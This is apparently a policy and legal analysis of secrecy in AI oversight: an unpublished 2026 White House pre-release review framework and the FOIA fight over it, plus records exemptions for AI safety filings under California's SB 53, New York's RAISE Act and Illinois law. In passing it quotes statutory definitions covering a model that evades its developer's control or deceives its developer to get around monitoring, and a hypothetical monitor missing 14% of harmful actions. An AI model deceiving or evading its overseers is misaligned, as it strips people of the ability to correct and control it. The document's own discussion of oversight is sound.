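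### What Executive Order 14409 promises

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up another route for government access, in consultation with several other offices.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd read the passage as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate, and the wording is vague enough to allow that reading.

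The same agencies had to design the voluntary framework for early government access. A developer can also use it to ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government's 30 days end when these partners get the model, so the general public could wait longer.

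The White House order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements but leaves all the details to the framework. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms would limit who hears about the model. Cybersecurity rules would guard against outside thieves, and insider-risk rules would guard against officials or contractors with legitimate logins. Terms on intellectual property and use would presumably stop the government from copying the technology or using the model for other tasks.

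A developer couldn't enforce these promises in court under the order alone, because section 5 states that the order creates no rights against the United States. The company would need the same promises in a binding agreement or a statute. Even then, collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers, the Congressional Research Service warns.

### A framework for the companies in the room

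The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the document with a group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present.

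The White House did not plan to publish the framework, even though the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official conceded this to reporters, but said that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This was the only explanation the White House gave in August, and it is hardly a reason. Forlini couldn't establish whether officials were worried about national security, wanted to avoid outside comment or had some other motive.

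People briefed on the meeting described some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It doesn't cover open models. Officials from several offices would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their release versions. Submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who used them.

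These second-hand accounts leave important points open. Axios' sources also said that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. If this means government employees, it is one of the protections that the order promised to developers. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean the company's own staff. In that case, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, a large step for a voluntary scheme. The framework's text would presumably settle which reading is right. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked in October whether the framework also prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a good deal to the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release.

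### Objections from several sides

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on the day of the White House announcement. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they asked what public process and standards officials use to decide that a model is too risky, what legal authority supports any restrictions, and how the process would protect companies' confidential business information. They evidently saw no conflict between publishing the standards and keeping the companies' secrets, and they offered to receive sensitive parts of the answer in a classified annex.

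In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations urged the President on 9 September to release the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needs these to write its own rules for frontier AI, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

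Smaller and open-source developers had made a similar complaint. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left them out of its conversations. According to Nolan, some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights can't tell whether they could submit a model. But Nolan also notes that exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. The complaint about secrecy seems stronger than the complaint about exclusion, because a small developer may gain or lose from being outside the scheme but can't plan for either without knowing what the scheme covers.

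### How voluntary is it?

The best defence of an unpublished framework is that it is voluntary. Companies can decline to take part, and those that do take part have read the terms, unlike people punished under secret law for breaking rules they never saw.

Events in June weaken this defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

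All of this happened before the framework existed, but a general counsel who remembers the events of June will still wonder what happens to a company that skips the voluntary review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates the evidence, because the order rules out mandatory licensing and no company is known to have suffered for refusing a review. But the framework probably puts more pressure on companies than "voluntary" suggests, which strengthens the case for publishing it.

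### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sought the text of the agreements by sending four agencies a *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) on 7 August. It asked for expedited processing and sued on 1 September, before any of the agencies had produced documents.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't find out why officials excluded them. It also argues that the information goes out of date within weeks, because developers release new models often and each release may bring another review under the hidden rules. The complaint contrasts the government with OpenAI and METR, which published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks afterward. Protect Democracy doesn't ask for the classified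 benchmarks or thresholds.

In September the two sides struck an agreement about the request, which Protect Democracy narrowed to four categories of records. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, answered that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The government's index of these records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises, lists the following:

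| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may have early access to a model, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Some of the exemption claims for the framework itself seem stronger than others. Exemption 1 covers only classified information, but a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Both can be correct, because officials can classify a document later or classify only part of it. But a judge will probably want to know when officials classified the framework and why they had discussed it with so many companies.

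For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber-threat information that companies share with the government. The act could well cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it is hard to see how it covers seven pages of procedure that officials wrote.

Under Exemption 5, the government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation and legal advice. These fit the draft executive order well but fit the framework much less, since it was apparently final and officials had reviewed it with outside companies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption's protection for deliberation doesn't extend to final decisions that operate as an agency's working law. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law, but that argument depends on how voluntary the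 framework is.

The draft order was also the only record the government offered when asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The draft predates the signed order by nine days, so even someone allowed to read it may not find that authority there.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. In early December the framework still appeared to be unpublished.

### Do the reasons for secret filings justify secret rules?

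The dispute depends on the difference between a filing, in which a company describes its model, and the framework, in which officials describe what they will do with the model. Tax systems make a similar distinction by keeping tax returns confidential but letting anyone read the tax code.

Developers want their filings kept private mainly because a rival could copy valuable methods. But as far as anyone has reported, the framework contains no company's methods. Officials also showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which compete with one another, so it is unlikely to contain anything one of them needs to keep from the others. The companies that haven't seen it are mostly smaller ones. The government seems to accept part of this argument, because it didn't claim Exemption 4, which covers business secrets, for the framework.

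Security is a better argument for secrecy. A filing may describe a vulnerability that the company hasn't fixed. The framework might help someone steal models if it explains where the government stores them and how it controls access. It might also show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA. But these are reasons for redacting particular passages, and they are unlikely to apply to all seven pages. The order already puts the most sensitive material, the benchmarks and the threshold, into a separate classified process. US tax authorities similarly publish the law but keep secret the formulas that help them choose which returns to audit.

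Developers are among the few outsiders with whom the order lets officials share the assessments. That makes the secrecy harder to explain as a way to stop companies from tuning a model to score just below a published threshold, since officials with that worry would have a reason to hide the threshold from developers.

Companies may well tell officials more if they expect their filings to stay private, but publishing the rules wouldn't expose any filing. It could even increase participation, because a developer that wasn't invited in August can't easily volunteer for a process whose rules it hasn't read.

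The administration could make a more practical case. Officials designed the scheme in 60 days and may want to revise it without a public fight over every clause. This is a fair reason to keep early drafts private, and perhaps to keep the text private during a short trial period, but it gets weaker with each model that officials review under the finished text. In a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) in support of the lawsuit, the editor of Tech Policy Press submitted an article warning that a process built on White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing frontier AI.

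It is harder to decide whether the names of the trusted partners should stay secret. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and customer lists are a common kind of business secret. Publishing the names might also help attackers identify organisations that hold a model with strong hacking abilities. But the 28 messages record a government decision about who gets early access to a valuable technology, and any favouritism would show up there first. Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any, but outsiders would have to trust that officials had followed them.

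Whether the rules are public also affects how much anyone could learn from a filing. Suppose a public federal standard required a company's monitoring to catch at least 90% of harmful actions. Someone who obtained entry (c) of the sample summary would see that a 14% miss rate fails the standard, and could ask what officials had done about it. If the standard were secret, the same person might find the number worrying but couldn't tell whether officials were supposed to act on it.

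## What exactly does SB 53 keep from the public?

SB 53 lets California withhold much of what AI companies file under it, though the law itself is public, unlike the White House's rules for reviewing AI models. Anyone can read a developer's general safety plan and its report on each model it releases. The state can withhold reports of serious incidents, reports from worried employees, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. The summaries are the hardest to get, because they go to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and SB 53 has no provision for sharing them with anyone else, including legislators.

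### What the law makes companies write

Most of these documents deal with "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

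A critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

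The theft of a model's weights wouldn't trigger a report under the first description if nobody was hurt. In July 2025 the bill still covered any unauthorised access to the weights, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. The public may not hear of such a theft today, but that is because the company doesn't have to report it, not because of the records exemption.

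SB 53 creates eight kinds of document:

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Can the public read it? | What the public copy may omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (the general safety plan) | Large frontier developer | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes | Necessary redactions, which the company must describe |
| Transparency report on a released model | Frontier developer; large ones add risk assessments | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes | Necessary redactions, which the company must describe |
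| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer or a member of the public | Cal OES | No right to it | Everything |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developer | Cal OES | No right to it | Everything |
| Employee report | Employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | No right to the state's copy | Everything |
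| Annual report on incidents, from January 2027 | Cal OES | Legislature and Governor | Not exempt | Names, trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Annual report on employee reports, from January 2027 | Attorney General | Legislature and Governor | Not exempt | The same, and anything that would identify the employee |
| Annual advice on the law's definitions, due by January 2027 | Department of Technology | Legislature | Not exempt | No special rule |

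A company only has to write a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. A model used only inside the company therefore never gets one, and the internal-use risk summary is the only regular document about its risks. The summary has to cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they approach assessing these risks and to follow their own framework, but the public can't read what the assessments found.

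SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES or the Attorney General to publish their annual reports, but anyone could request a copy because the exemption doesn't cover them. Cal OES already posts reports on other subjects, such as cybersecurity in schools, on its *Reports to the Legislature* page.

### Redactions in published documents

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact passages from a published framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and its reasons, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the full text for five years.

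Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. If a company blacked out its whole approach to testing and cited trade secrets, a journalist could ask why its rivals had published theirs.

Nobody outside the company routinely sees the unredacted text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols on request. SB 53 contains no such right, though the Attorney General could presumably still demand the text in an investigation. The company should still have it because of the five-year retention rule.

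The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to the duty to justify redactions. Their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in a second analysis in September 2025, argued that the law should instead exempt confidential information from disclosure. That would be easier for companies, but readers couldn't tell whether a document was complete or left out the most important information.

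### An exemption for whole documents

The California Public Records Act lets people see any record an agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps, unless an exemption applies. According to *California Public Records Act Primer* (Chadwick, Loy and colleagues, 2023), an agency has 10 calendar days to answer a request and can take 14 more in unusual circumstances. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. If no specific exemption applies, the agency can withhold a record under a catch-all exemption, but only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure on the facts of the case.

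Section 22757.13(f) exempts all incident reports, internal-use reports and covered employees' reports, so Cal OES doesn't have to defend secrecy for each entry of the sample summary, as it would have had to under the catch-all. It only has to show that a document belongs to one of these classes, not that the document contains a trade secret or that its release would harm anyone. The exemption has no expiry date, so the description of a fault that engineers fixed in 2026 can still be secret in 2040.

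The state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly. This should help people requesting borderline documents, but it won't do much for those requesting documents named in the clause.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and the exemption appears to cover their reports as well as companies' documents. A researcher who files a report can still publish it, because the exemption only limits what the state has to release.

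SB 53's public-records exemption may not cover some urgent reports. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES, so the police would need another reason to withhold their copy, probably the CPRA's exemption for investigations.

### Could the state publish a report if it wanted to?

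A CPRA exemption lets an agency withhold a record but doesn't by itself forbid the agency to release it. In *City of Gilroy v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) repeated an earlier ruling that exemptions are "permissive, not mandatory". In *Gilroy*, a legal charity had asked for police body-camera footage of homeless camps being cleared. The city maintained that the footage was exempt but released some of it to avoid a dispute.

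An agency can't do this if another law prohibits disclosure. SB 53's need-to-know rule is probably such a law for internal-use risk summaries, since an official who posted the sample summary online would plainly break it.

SB 53 is less clear about incident reports. It lists the bodies that may receive them from the state: the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. A company would argue that this list is complete and so excludes the public. The state could reply that the Legislature writes an explicit ban when it wants one. *California Government Code § 8592.45* makes certain cybersecurity reports and plans confidential and adds that they "shall not be disclosed pursuant to any state law", while SB 53 only exempts incident reports from one act.

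The state's reading seems better, at least for incidents that don't involve internal use. The need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. An incident report about a model used internally could therefore fall under that rule too.

Cal OES has promised more secrecy than the statute clearly requires. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites people to submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries "confidentially". A company that relied on this wording could sue to prevent the release of its incident report. The California Court of Appeal (2018) called this kind of lawsuit a "reverse-CPRA action". It is the state counterpart of a reverse-FOIA suit. An exemption alone does not prohibit disclosure, so the company would presumably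 have to find another law that does. This should be easier for a summary than for an incident report.

Officials also might not keep these documents for long. Guerrero held that the CPRA doesn't require an agency to preserve exempt records for three years after it refuses to release them. Gilroy had destroyed its older footage under a one-year retention policy. SB 53 doesn't set how long Cal OES must keep the summaries, and the five-year rule applies only to the full text of documents that companies publish with redactions. Other laws set retention periods for some public records, but if the Legislature opened the summaries to the public in 2032, some from 2026 might no longer exist.

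### Counts, letters and emails

Section 22757.13(f) exempts reports, but not every record that mentions one. The CPRA's ordinary rules apply to the logs, letters and emails that would show how many summaries Cal OES has received, which companies sent them and whether anyone at the office replied with a question.

A total should be the easiest information to get, because it reveals nothing about any one company. Cal OES would struggle to show that the public interest in hiding it clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. A list of the companies that filed summaries should be nearly as easy to get, because every large frontier developer that assesses these risks has to file one, and the list would mostly reflect badly on companies missing from it. Cal OES would have a better case for hiding the names of companies that reported incidents, since a name alone would reveal that something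 serious had happened at that company.

A large developer that sets its own schedule for the summaries must tell Cal OES in writing. That letter is worth requesting separately, because it isn't a report of a risk assessment and the exemption doesn't seem to cover it. It would show how often the company thinks it should report to the state.

Disclosure of correspondence is harder to predict. Suppose a Cal OES official emails the company to ask why its monitoring missed 14% of harmful actions. The office would surely black out the figure, which comes from an exempt report. It would have less reason to hide the date of the email, the fact that it asked about monitoring, or whether the company replied.

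Cal OES could try two other arguments for withholding the whole email. The first is that the catch-all exemption can protect officials' deliberations, though that argument suits an internal memo better than a letter to a company. The second is that the CPRA exempts records of investigations. An earlier version of that provision named both Cal OES and the Attorney General. But Chadwick and colleagues explain that ordinary material placed in an investigative file becomes exempt only once the prospect of enforcement is "concrete and definite". A routine question about a quarterly filing probably wouldn't meet that test. It might if the Attorney General were preparing a case against the company, and the material would then stay exempt even after the case ended.

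Requests like these are about what the state did, so the state would find it harder to justify a refusal as protecting a company's secrets. They are probably a journalist's best use of the CPRA here.

### What can reach legislators

Section 22757.13(e) lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature after weighing the risks of sharing them. They don't have to send any, so a legislator who asks for a report may not get it.

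The clause doesn't mention internal-use risk summaries. Combined with the need-to-know rule, this omission suggests that Cal OES can't volunteer a summary to a legislator. The chair of an oversight committee could claim a need to know, but the rule limits access to "personnel", an odd word for an elected member of another branch of government.

The annual reports won't fill this gap. Cal OES's report has to cover the critical safety incidents the agency has reviewed, and the Attorney General's has to cover the employee reports that office has reviewed. Neither has to cover the internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer, but it doesn't expressly require the agency to review the summaries.

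Legislators may not learn much from the incident reports either, because the information must be anonymised and aggregated. The definition of an incident is so narrow that Cal OES might review only one or two in a year. It could hardly describe them in detail without letting readers match them to a company in the news.

Legislative committees in California can also issue subpoenas. SB 53 doesn't mention this power, and its exemption applies only to the CPRA, the law that members of the public use to request records. Under Section 5, the act doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A committee could therefore demand a summary from Cal OES, or the company's own copy. Cal OES might cite the need-to-know rule, and the company might cite its trade secrets. The text doesn't settle the matter, but the committee would have the better argument against Cal OES, since nothing in SB 53 suggests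 that the need-to-know rule was meant to override a legislative subpoena.

The committee would know what to ask for, because the law requires these filings. But a subpoena is slow and confrontational, so it is better suited to a scandal than to routine oversight based on documents that companies produce every three months.

When Cal OES shares an incident report, a different records law may apply to the copy. The Legislature's records are covered by the Legislative Open Records Act, which SB 53's exemption doesn't mention. If Cal OES sends the report to a federal agency, a journalist can request that copy under FOIA and make the arguments for disclosure that section 22757.13(f) rules out in California.

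Information might also reach the federal government through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the portal. California law requires the center to work closely with the US Department of Homeland Security, including by sharing cyber-threat information from private companies. It isn't clear whether the exposed password in entry (b) counts as threat information. If it does, the center would have to reconcile its duty to share it with its duty to restrict access.

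### Reports that never reach California

Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent, but it needn't require any report to California. A company that chose to follow the federal standard could then report incidents only to a federal agency. The journalist would have to use FOIA, which might be an improvement. The internal-use risk summary would still go to Cal OES, because the substitution doesn't cover the section that requires it.

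Federal contracts could create a less welcome gap. Section 5 provides that SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a nondisclosure clause forbade a company to discuss a model under federal review with anyone else, the company could argue that it had to leave the model out of its California summary. The argument would fail if the agreement weren't a contract, and CAISI's memoranda of understanding may well not be contracts. But the federal terms are unpublished, so Cal OES would have trouble checking the company's claim.

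### How the summaries became secret

The exemption began in SB 1047. Under that bill, developers would have published redacted copies of their safety protocols and of annual reports by independent auditors. The Attorney General could have requested the full versions, which would have been exempt from the CPRA, but the public would still have had the redacted copies.

SB 1047 was also more open in other ways. It contained no special exemption for incident reports, so the CPRA's ordinary rules would have governed them. It would have let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish an employee's complaint, with confidential or dangerous details removed, if this served the public interest.

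SB 53 initially followed this approach. The July 2025 version required large developers to post any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites, on a schedule they set in advance. They could redact the assessments under the same rules that now govern frameworks.

After the bill changed on 5 September, developers would no longer have to publish their internal-use assessments and would instead give Cal OES confidential summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping the independent audits planned from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

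The amendment closed the documents to the public and replaced each assessment with a summary. Redactions aside, Cal OES now receives less than the July bill would have made available to anyone online. An argument about public disclosure can explain why the filing became confidential, but not why the state should get a shorter version.

It isn't clear who asked for this change. The opponents named in the analysis were mostly trade associations and business groups, and Anthropic supported the bill. Even after the change, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that, without "ironclad safeguards" at Cal OES, criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries.

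That is a reasonable worry about any collection of security weaknesses, but the passage the coalition cited from Newsom's expert report on frontier AI only partly supports it. According to the passage, general details about a model's risks can be public without undermining security, while concrete vulnerabilities call for care and advance notice to those who can fix them. This would justify hiding the exposed password in entry (b) of the sample summary and probably publishing the miss rate in entry (c).

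Outsiders had little time to object to the amended bill, which appeared about a week before the final votes. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The reason the Legislature gave

Since 2004, California's constitution has required any new limit on access to public records to come with findings explaining what interest it protects and why that interest needs protection. Section 6 of SB 53 states the finding for this exemption, which is that the three kinds of report may include details that, if made public, "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident."

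The Legislature's stated reason for the exemption is safety, and its finding doesn't mention trade secrets. Legislators clearly had trade secrets in mind, since several other clauses of SB 53 mention them and the equivalent finding in SB 1047 referred to "corporate proprietary information". The exemption still protects a company's training methods as firmly as anything else in its report.

This reason fits the exposed password well. It fits the training method in entry (a) only if someone could misuse the method to cause harm, and it hardly fits the miss rate. The finding avoids this difficulty by using the word "may". Because some of these reports may contain something dangerous, the law exempts all of them in full.

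Exempting whole documents assures companies that nothing will get out. It also spares officials from having to decide under a 10-day deadline which sentence would help an attacker, when one mistake could expose a serious weakness. But section 22757.12(f) already offers a solution by making the company do the redacting. The company knows best which details are dangerous and has a strong incentive to remove them. The Legislature could have required a redacted public copy and still exempted the full one, as SB 1047 did for audit reports.

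A requester could ask a court to read the exemption only as broadly as its purpose requires. The constitution's rule that exemptions be read narrowly would support that argument, but section 22757.13(f) covers these reports without qualification, and a judge would probably apply it as written.

### The sample summary in Sacramento

If the journalist from the FOIA example sent a request to Cal OES, the office could refuse to release all three entries with one sentence citing section 22757.13(f). It wouldn't have to ask the company for evidence of harm, or release entry (c) even though that entry can be separated from entry (a). The journalist could sue, but the judge would have little to decide beyond whether the document is an internal-use report.

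Under the July 2025 version of the bill, the company would have published the underlying assessment. It would have redacted the training method as a trade secret and the exposed password for cybersecurity, and briefly described each redaction. The 14% miss rate would have been harder to hide. The company might have argued that the figure would encourage attackers or interest competitors, but it would have needed to show that the redaction was necessary, so the public would probably have seen the figure.

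The figure could still come out if the company releases the model, because the company's transparency report must then summarise the catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework and their results. If the monitoring test was one of these assessments, the company has to cover it, although a vague sentence about "generally effective" monitoring might be enough. If the company keeps the model in-house, it doesn't have to publish even that.

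Unless the company publishes the summary itself, the journalist would have better odds requesting it from CAISI, assuming the company also gave CAISI a copy. A federal agency would at least have to defend withholding entry (c). The most the journalist could realistically hope to get from Cal OES is an email asking the company about its monitoring, with the number blacked out.

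## How do New York, Illinois, the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line?

Like California, New York and Illinois would flatly refuse the journalist's request for the sample summary, because both exempt this kind of document by name. The European Union and the United Kingdom have no such exemption for AI companies' filings. Officials there would have to justify a refusal under general access laws, mostly by showing what harm disclosure would do. The UK also differs in that its testers publish findings about models that companies have shown them before release.

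### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers passed separately. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the filings. It hired its first full-time employee only in September, Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

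In New York, large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment for models they use internally, normally every three months. The office has to agree to any other schedule, whereas a company in California can pick another reasonable one and notify the state. Companies in New York must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days.

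*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, as reproduced by Public.Law, exempts both kinds of report from the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) without requiring evidence of harm. Without that provision, the office would probably have had to rely on FOIL's ordinary exemption for business information, which requires a risk of "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position. That test resembles the federal one that the Supreme Court discarded in *Argus Leader*, and it would have been hard to show that disclosing the 14% miss rate in entry (c) met it.

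New York's law allows more sharing inside government than California's. The New York office can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's sharing clause doesn't cover the summaries. So a New York official could probably give the sample summary to a legislative committee, but an official at Cal OES probably couldn't.

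Any report that the office passes to another government body stays exempt under New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL). FOIL also covers the state legislature's records, whereas in California a separate records law governs the copy that legislators receive.

New York can't change the records laws of other governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators to send the reports securely to other states. That would protect the reports from hackers, but wouldn't by itself protect them from a records request in a state that has no exemption for them. New York would first have to check each recipient's law or get a binding promise of confidentiality.

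In New York, the public gets roughly what it gets in California, namely large developers' safety frameworks and a transparency report for each newly released model. The redaction rules in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) match California's.

Two other provisions go further than California's. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the office to publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, a registration form that covers matters such as ownership. Anyone can therefore see, without a records request, which companies the state believes it supervises. A company that chooses to report incidents under an approved federal standard instead must send New York a copy at the same time. California has no such rule, so its officials might never see those reports.

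The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about the aftermath of an incident. For example, the office could require a company to post a redacted account once engineers have fixed the fault. This wouldn't conflict with the FOIL exemption, which limits only what the public can demand from the office. This power may be the most important difference from California, though the office hired its first full-time employee in September and is unlikely to write ambitious rules soon.

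Negotiations over New York's RAISE Act removed some of the access that state officials would have had. The earlier version let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a company's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final text has no such right, although its rulemaking clause would let the office require companies to submit their frameworks. Lawmakers also dropped a third-party audit from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

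Some of this may return in a proposed successor, "RAISE Act 2.0". It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A separate bill from April, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public officers law* (2026), would make organisations re-apply periodically to keep their records exempt from FOIL. That would suit something like entry (b), the exposed password, because the reason to withhold it ends once engineers fix the vulnerability. But it isn't clear that the bill would cover records that the RAISE Act itself exempts.

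### Illinois

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to adopt a frontier AI safety law, and its main addition is a mandatory independent audit. The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

In Illinois, companies send internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Staff can see information about internal use only if they have a "specific need to know." The agency or the attorney general can share incident reports with the General Assembly, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks. As in California, the clause that allows this sharing doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

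From 2028, each large developer must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full text of documents that the company published with redactions. In return, the company can demand confidentiality, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor checking the sample summary could probably ask for the test logs behind the 14% figure, which Illinois officials have no routine way to see.

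The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

State officials don't clearly have a right to the unredacted report. If they ask for access, the company must grant it "with redactions", but the act's general rule allows only redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Officials may therefore be able to get a fuller version than the public if the company's "appropriate" redactions went beyond the necessary ones. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from its Freedom of Information Act, which suggests that officials will sometimes have them. The attorney general might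 obtain one in an investigation, or a company might hand one over voluntarily.

Illinois exempts five classes of record: incident reports, internal-use reports, unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers that reach the state, and employees' reports. The last exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers employee reports made "under Section 30", but the employee protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 deals with companies' other legal duties. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it, but a requester could argue for the literal wording.

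Under the state's ordinary records rule, reprinted in the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation*, an agency could redact the exempt parts of the sample summary but would have to release the rest. The new act exempts the whole internal-use report, so the agency does not have to release any of it.

#### Who checks the redactions?

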